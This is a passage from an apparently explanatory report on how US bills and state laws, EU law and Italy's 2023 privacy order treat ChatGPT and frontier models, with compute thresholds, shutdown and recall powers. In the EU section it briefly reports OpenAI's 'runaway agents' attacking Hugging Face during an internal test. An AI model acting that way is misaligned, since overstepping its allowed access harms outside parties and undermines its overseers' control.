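Sanders argues that company leaders who admit they are losing control shouldn't be allowed to make their products more advanced. His office points out that the major AI companies promised to halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, and says that "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps" to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees agree. Juan Felipe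 Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

These arguments support stopping the next models but give little reason to remove the present ones. The pause is consistent with that, but the provisions on precursors are not, because they could cover a chatbot that has been on sale for a year without causing a disaster.

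The most common objection is that a pause in one country lets others catch up. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban, because the pause would stop American companies from making ordinary improvements that their foreign competitors could still make. How much of their lead they would lose depends mainly on how long the department took to write its rules. OpenAI would probably keep most of its lead if that took six months, but this would be much less likely if it took three years.

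Some people who share the sponsors' fears don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier asked Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an enforceable and verifiable deal.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also called for more government oversight of AI, but the outline for legislation he published on 30 November 2026 rejects a pause. Without one, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep releasing new models while the government wrote its rules. Users would get repairs and upgrades without interruption, but they would also get more powerful systems before anyone outside the companies had the authority to block them, which is what Sanders and Casar want to prevent. Amodei isn't a neutral judge, because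 Anthropic earns its money from such releases, but he could still be right about the drawbacks of a pause.

Press coverage did not always make clear how much the bill would leave alone. The headline of Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, omits the word "advanced", so a reader could assume that the pause applies to every chatbot. Tom's Guide told ChatGPT users that the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". That is true of the pause, but it is more doubtful for a flagship model under the rules on precursors.

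### After the November elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Republicans controlled Congress and the Associated Press described it as unlikely to pass. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that neither version had left committee when Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections.

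Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act, which would also give them a chance to settle the definitions. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, wants a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda from the first day.

The election result isn't good evidence that voters want any of this. Landes cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres, with about 33 restrictive measures passing. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and residents can reject a data centre in their town and still use ChatGPT.

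A Democratic majority would also have to get the bill past Trump. In Executive Order 14409, he rejected what he called overly burdensome regulation and ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, but the Act would require such approval. If he vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. Unless he changes his mind, OpenAI is unlikely to face either the pause or the ban before his term ends in January 2029.

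## EU law: general-purpose models, systemic risk and ChatGPT's reach

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, uses the same threshold of 10^25 operations as the American bill. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft, but can continue to train and sell the model. The Act also uses other criteria, including what a model can do, how many people use it and what they use it for. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies to ChatGPT because of how many people use it each month.

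### How ChatGPT changed the draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing between job applicants. The maker of an ordinary chatbot would mainly have had to tell people they were talking to a machine.

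ChatGPT fitted badly into this scheme because it has no single purpose. The same model can write a limerick for one user and rank job applicants for another. Treating every possible use as an intended one would have made all of ChatGPT high-risk. But if lawmakers had looked only at OpenAI's stated purpose, OpenAI would have had almost no duties despite knowing the most about the model, and smaller firms would have had to answer for a model they couldn't inspect.

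National governments were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT launched, and they agreed on their version of the Act six days later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, adding separate duties for developers of what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful, with 10^25 operations used in training as the main threshold. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was then one of very few models above it.

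The Act keeps its rules for specific uses alongside the new ones. The high-risk requirements for recruitment, credit scoring and other listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, later than originally planned, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An employer who set up ChatGPT to rank applicants could then have to meet these requirements, regardless of the size of the model behind it.

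### General-purpose models and the 10^23 mark

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A draft from April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP.

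The threshold is low by the standards of today's chatbots, and even GPT-3 would exceed it. To support the threshold, the guidelines list eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The compute threshold for general-purpose models is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, whereas the Australian treaty brief would have banned training a much smaller one. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out.

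Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The last requirement is why OpenAI published its vague summary for GPT-6 Astra.

### Systemic risk above 10^25

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

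The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore often hear about a model long before the public does.

The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run, according to *Recital 111* in the Act's explanatory preamble. If OpenAI trained a small model on a large one's answers, the computing used to produce those answers would count, but the computing used to train the large model probably wouldn't. Aguirre would count both, and the MIRI draft would count neither.

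A developer can contest the presumption, a defence the MIRI draft doesn't allow. Along with the notification, OpenAI could submit evidence that a model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the evidence doesn't convince the Commission, the model stays in the class.

The Commission also has to amend the thresholds when necessary as hardware and training methods improve. Raising them would exempt older models from the heavier duties, while lowering them would cover models trained more efficiently. The developers of those newly covered models would face more paperwork and testing, whereas lowering the limit in Miotti's treaty would make existing products illegal.

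### Designating smaller models

A compute threshold can miss a strong model trained with little compute, or a mediocre one that many people use. The Commission can therefore designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, reach among businesses and number of registered end users. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

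This power matters most for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model behind ChatGPT's free plan. Even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could consider designating it because so many people use it. OpenAI could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gave new reasons.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can use such a list to check whether a chatbot's model is classified as having systemic risk, even if the developer never discloses the model's training compute.

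### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

Few companies will reach that level. For gpt-oss-120B, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the model's estimated compute. About 5 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so if a hospital fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of medical text, the formula for training compute would give 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a 50,000th of the limit.

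If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For gpt-oss-120B, the second limit would be about 50 times lower than the one under the ordinary rule. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to look for a decent estimate first.

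The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer's changes to its own model. Under the guidelines, these changes are part of the same model's lifecycle, so OpenAI's correction to GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 did not legally create a new model. OpenAI needed no permission for the correction, though it has to keep its documentation up to date.

### GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120B under the tests

| Test | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120B |
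|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | yes | yes |
| Presumed systemic risk | yes, by Epoch AI's estimate | no, at about half the threshold |
| Evidence against the presumption | newer models far surpass it | none needed |
| Designation by the Commission | possible if its compute was really below 10^25 | possible |
| Modification that makes a new provider | above about 7 × 10^24 FLOP | above about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
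| When the duties begin | 2 August 2027 | on release |

GPT-4 would be a general-purpose model even at the bottom of Epoch AI's margin of error, but it is less clear whether it still poses systemic risk. The presumption of systemic risk depends on a fixed number, while high-impact capabilities are judged against the best current models. GPT-4 stopped being one of those long ago, so OpenAI would have a good case for removing it from the systemic-risk class. It may never need to make that case, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4.

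OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on 5 August 2025, three days too late for that grace period. But it released the model under a free licence, and the Act exempts such models from some duties, as SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains. OpenAI can skip the technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption would end if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. The model's reach would be hard to measure, since people who run downloaded copies themselves don't register with OpenAI.

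### What the chatbot's users must be told

The Act also has rules for finished products that apply regardless of training compute. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It is presumably obvious in the ChatGPT app, so the duty matters more when the same model answers as "Anna" on an insurance company's website, where users may not realise that she is an AI.

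Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. The Legal 500 reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Replacing the model inside ChatGPT with a smaller one wouldn't release OpenAI from either duty.

The Act's outright bans mostly target uses of AI, such as social scoring and certain manipulative techniques. The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A small image generator built for this purpose is illegal, while GPT-6 Astra is legal, although it was trained with perhaps thousands of times as much compute. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission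 is still collecting comments on how the ban applies.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to those that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to get such a designation.

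The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The European Commission noted in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT responds to users' queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026 (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). That figure is three and a half times the threshold and excludes people who use ChatGPT only to chat.

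Some lawyers doubted that the label fits. Joan Barata, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, argued before the designation that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search. He wanted the law to distinguish tools that help people search from those that write elaborate answers, even if the answers start from a search. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued instead that the law should look at the function a service performs. The second view seems closer to how people use the product, since someone who asks ChatGPT which pharmacy is open is using it much as they used Google.

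The alternative was to call ChatGPT an online platform, like Reddit. Platforms publish material from their users, and the law generally protects them from liability for it. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the platform label would have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's content, which might have given OpenAI a defence when the answers cause harm.

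It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In Stan's example, a request to list the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see more room for the Commission to oversee the rest of ChatGPT. They point out that its decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that OpenAI has to assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission has also claimed the power to examine such systems. If OpenAI disagrees, the EU's courts will probably have to settle the dispute.

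From January 2027 OpenAI must assess risks to minors, mental health, elections and public security every year, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. (Hajdari gives the deadline as the end of November, but the Commission's date is January.) These duties depend on the size of ChatGPT's audience, whichever model it runs on. ChatGPT would keep the designation even if it ran on GPT-2, at least until its audience had stayed below 45 million for a year. A start-up with a million users could offer GPT-6 Astra through its own chatbot without falling under the strictest rules.

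OpenAI can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. The service could also be blocked temporarily, though this is very unlikely. The Irish regulator could ask a court for a block if a serious breach continued after the Commission had tried everything else and involved a crime that threatened people's lives or safety. So far the Commission's penalties under the DSA have been fines, the largest being €550 million for the marketplace AliExpress.

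### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for changes. Article 93 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". A developer who refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

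The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with OpenAI, which could offer to fix the problem, for instance by adding safeguards or limiting a dangerous feature. The Commission can make such promises binding and close the case.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same meanings presumably apply to models. Withdrawal would stop OpenAI from offering a model to new customers, and a recall would also disable it for existing ones. If the Commission recalled GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could switch ChatGPT's European subscribers to another model, but switching would take more work for businesses that had built products on Astra. People in Brazil or Japan could keep using Astra, since the order would apply only to the EU market.

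A recall of gpt-oss-120B would achieve much less, because OpenAI couldn't disable the copies that people already have.

Authorities would need a different power to close ChatGPT itself. The AI Act lets them order the withdrawal or recall of an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and such an order would cover the whole product. The AI Office would probably be responsible for ChatGPT, because OpenAI supplies both the model and the service. National data protection authorities can also act on their own, as Italy's did in 2023.

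The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any general-purpose model by early December 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

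On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

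Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. This is a fair criticism of the 10^25 threshold, because a developer could avoid the presumption by understating its compute, and the Commission might not notice.

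Withdrawal would also be a poor remedy for the incidents that prompted the threat. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and taking a model off the European market doesn't stop its developer from running it in an American laboratory. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission can take a model away from ChatGPT's European users, but it has no comparable power to stop OpenAI from training the next one in the United States.

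## US laws that begin at 10^26 operations

American rule-makers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. President Biden introduced it in an executive order on 30 October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. As far as outsiders could tell, no model on sale at the time had reached it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that amount, so OpenAI did not have to report anything about the model running in ChatGPT.

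### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

A company that crossed the limit had to report to the federal government but did not need permission to train or sell the model. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also sets a much lower limit, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A biological model trained with as much compute as GPT-3 would therefore have been reportable, even though GPT-4, which used about 67 times as much, was not. Concern about pathogens presumably motivated the lower limit, since the order also commissions a study of how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks.

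Companies also had to report the location and total power of any large computing cluster. The order defined this as a set of machines in one data centre, linked by fast connections, with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that speed. Running at 40% of it, they would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the two limits are reasonably consistent.

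All these figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent ones. The order contains no explanation for them, but a limit above every existing model spared companies from reporting products they already sold and would let officials learn about the next generation of models as companies built them.

The order also defines a "dual-use foundation model", partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters) and partly by dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model meets this definition even if the version users get has safeguards against such requests, so regulators would have had to judge the model itself. It is unclear whether the Sanders and Casar bill would require the same.

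President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. By then, state legislators had copied its threshold of 10^26 operations into their own bills.

### Executive Order 14409 and its classified test

Trump's order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, has no compute limit. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for setting the threshold. According to Defense One (2026), the administration had changed its approach after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how quickly AI could find security flaws.

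A small model that is very good at breaking into computers could be covered even if a much larger model without that ability could not. GPT-6 Astra is very likely covered, since OpenAI rated it "Critical", but its users can't check this because the test is secret.

The "covered model" label has little effect on what people can use. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and similar bodies get access to covered models where appropriate, so it may widen access to these models.

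### SB 1047 and the meaning of "full shutdown"

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it was about models that "as far as we know, do not exist today", the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

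An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. Renting it for that long costs $100 million at $1.44 an hour, or $139 million at the roughly $2 an hour implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. As computing became cheaper, runs just above 10^26 would have cost less than $100 million and dropped out of scope. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, apart from inflation adjustments. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a run of that size would still have been exempt because it would have cost only about $14 million.

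Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defines this as stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping any covered model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives include unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so the model inside a phone app would have counted if OpenAI controlled it.

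The definition leaves out copies that other people control, such as stolen copies and downloads of an open-weight model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reassured open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". A copy run by a business partner, like GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing, is harder to classify because the bill doesn't define control. OpenAI might have had a contractual right to stop such a copy without access to the machines running it.

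A full shutdown would not necessarily have taken ChatGPT offline. GPT-4 was below the limit, so OpenAI could have switched off a stronger model and moved its users back to GPT-4. The bill also left much of the decision to the developer, which had to specify in advance when it would shut a model down and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Another clause would have barred developers from offering a covered model to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

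### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to judging models by their cost and the number of computations. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

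The first objection is a good one, and it applies more strongly to SB 1047 than to Biden's order because the bill had no separate limit for biological models. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a model that writes birthday greetings for one customer may help another with a cyberattack. Rules based on use can work alongside a compute limit, as California's separate law on companion chatbots does, but they don't specify what precautions a laboratory should take before it trains a model.

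### Three state laws with the same limit

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations. It drops the cost test and the shutdown requirement, and mostly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
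| Revenue test for the heavier duties | more than $500 million in the previous year | same | same |
| Later fine-tuning | counts towards the total | same | presumably the same |
| Distillation | no special rule | original rule dropped in 2026 | presumably no special rule |
| Notable extra duty | | large developers must file a disclosure statement | large developers need a yearly outside audit |
| Status in December 2026 | in force since 1 January 2026 | takes effect 1 January 2027 | takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

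By September 2025, at least one product exceeded the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, took five times the limit to train. GPT-6 Astra very probably exceeds it too, given the number of chips OpenAI used to train the model. GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are below it.

SB 53 doesn't address Newsom's worry about small, specialised models. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model must be a "foundation model", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model built only to design proteins would probably be exempt, even if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

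None of the three laws requires a developer to withdraw a chatbot because of its size. New York's comes closest to requiring a licence. The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers little more than names, addresses, owners and contact persons. If OpenAI failed to file one, it could not lawfully run Astra for New Yorkers, but it could still offer them ChatGPT with a model below the limit.

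Illinois Senate Democrats nevertheless described the companies covered by the state's law as those developing "advanced models such as ChatGPT and Claude". OpenAI is covered, but some of the rules apply only to its frontier models. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new Astra, but may not have to for the cheap model on the free plan.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

SB 53 counts operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. GPT-4 would have needed another 7.9 × 10^25 operations to exceed the limit, almost four times its original training, so a few rounds of corrections would not have been enough.

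The rule is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25. The total exceeds the limit, but a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and neither company has done so alone. A court could decide that the earlier operations count toward the start-up's total, or that the model has no responsible frontier developer. SB 1047 was clearer for models already covered. Anyone who fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

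New York originally had a rule for distillation as well. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At $2 an hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. If OpenAI had trained the free plan's model on Astra's answers, the rule could easily have covered that model.

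The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced most of this with California's wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the new definition of a covered model as matching California's. The amendment removed the distillation rule and a $100 million cost test like the one in SB 1047. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Illinois also based its law on California's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so its rules on modified models are probably much the same.

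### The $500 million test

The heaviest duties in all three states fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI easily passes this test, since it has more than 100 million paying subscribers and would need only about $5 a year from each.

Suppose instead that a laboratory with $50 million in sales raises $1 billion from investors and spends about half of it training a model as large as Grok 4. Investment isn't revenue, so the laboratory would be an ordinary frontier developer. In California it would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Unlike OpenAI, it would not need to write and follow a public safety framework or publish summaries of its risk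 assessments. New York's fines for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large developers, and the Illinois audit requirement would not apply to the laboratory either, as Latham & Watkins explain. But if a rich company owned the laboratory, the parent's revenue would count and the laboratory would lose these exemptions.

California's legislature included a revenue test to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This is defensible for a law about paperwork, because a company with large sales can afford the lawyers and probably has more users who could be harmed. But the test also exempts small companies at the frontier, which can presumably pay for a safety framework if they can pay for a training run of this size. In a worldwide halt, a revenue test would create a serious loophole, because developers could move their largest runs to new, independent companies with no revenue.

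### A limit that may rise

Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, so they will also cover Chinese companies whose models cross the threshold.

Congress could override the states, and Trump has pressed for a single national policy in *Executive Order 14365* (Federal Register, 2025). California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions so that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. If the legislature raises the limit as the largest models grow, Grok 4 could drop out of scope without becoming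 less capable. Yudkowsky and Miotti instead wanted their limits to fall as training methods improved.

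## Italy's block on ChatGPT and other rules written for chatbots

A privacy law made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, something none of the American compute thresholds has done anywhere. On 30 March, a day after TIME published Yudkowsky's essay, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order telling OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers nearly any organisation that handles personal data, including one that only runs a mailing list.

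### The order and OpenAI's response

Ten days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users other people's conversations and payment details. The Garante mentioned the leak in its press statement, which VareseNews (2023) reprinted, but most of its objections did not depend on the leak. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and, in the Garante's view, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, repeats two further grounds. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. It also did not check users' ages, although OpenAI intended it only for people over 13.

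The order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to limit or ban data processing. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Ignoring it could have cost OpenAI up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

The Garante had ordered OpenAI to stop processing data, which left the company little choice but to close the service, because a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user typed. ChatGPT stayed available in Italy for most of 31 March (Casilli, 2023, *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*). That evening Sam Altman announced its withdrawal, and OpenAI began blocking Italian internet addresses.

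Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini soon objected to the block, saying that many companies and young people used ChatGPT for work and that he hoped they would get it back as soon as possible. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. One condition, with a later deadline of 15 May, was an information campaign in the main Italian media.

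ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had added an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Neither change required altering the models, so the chatbot was essentially the same as before.

### A fine that did not last

The Garante continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak, identify a legal basis before training on personal data, or run the required media campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

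In March 2026 a Rome court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a single European base deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it is based. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing violations but kept those it considered complete. The judge ruled that the Garante should have handed over the entire case because it had not yet reached a final decision.

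The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after, described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. The full reasoning became public only on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026).

The annulment covered the 2024 fine but did not affect the original block, since no lead authority existed in March 2023. Repeating the block would be harder for Italy now that the Irish authority is the lead. Italy could still use an emergency procedure, which the judge mentioned as one of the exceptions, but measures taken under it can last at most three months. The Irish authority would normally decide on anything longer, and its decision could affect ChatGPT across the EU.

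### How much the block hurt

Economists could study the block as a natural experiment because Italians suddenly lost ChatGPT while their neighbours kept it. Three of the studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compare changes in Italy with those in similar countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. The paper counted output as publishing a finished version of a program, which is rare. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of doing so on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. The sample had about 960 such Italians, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Broader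 measures of their activity showed no significant change.

A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after. They found no significant effect on overall output, though Italian users closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests for changes). Italian users with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their code. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty.

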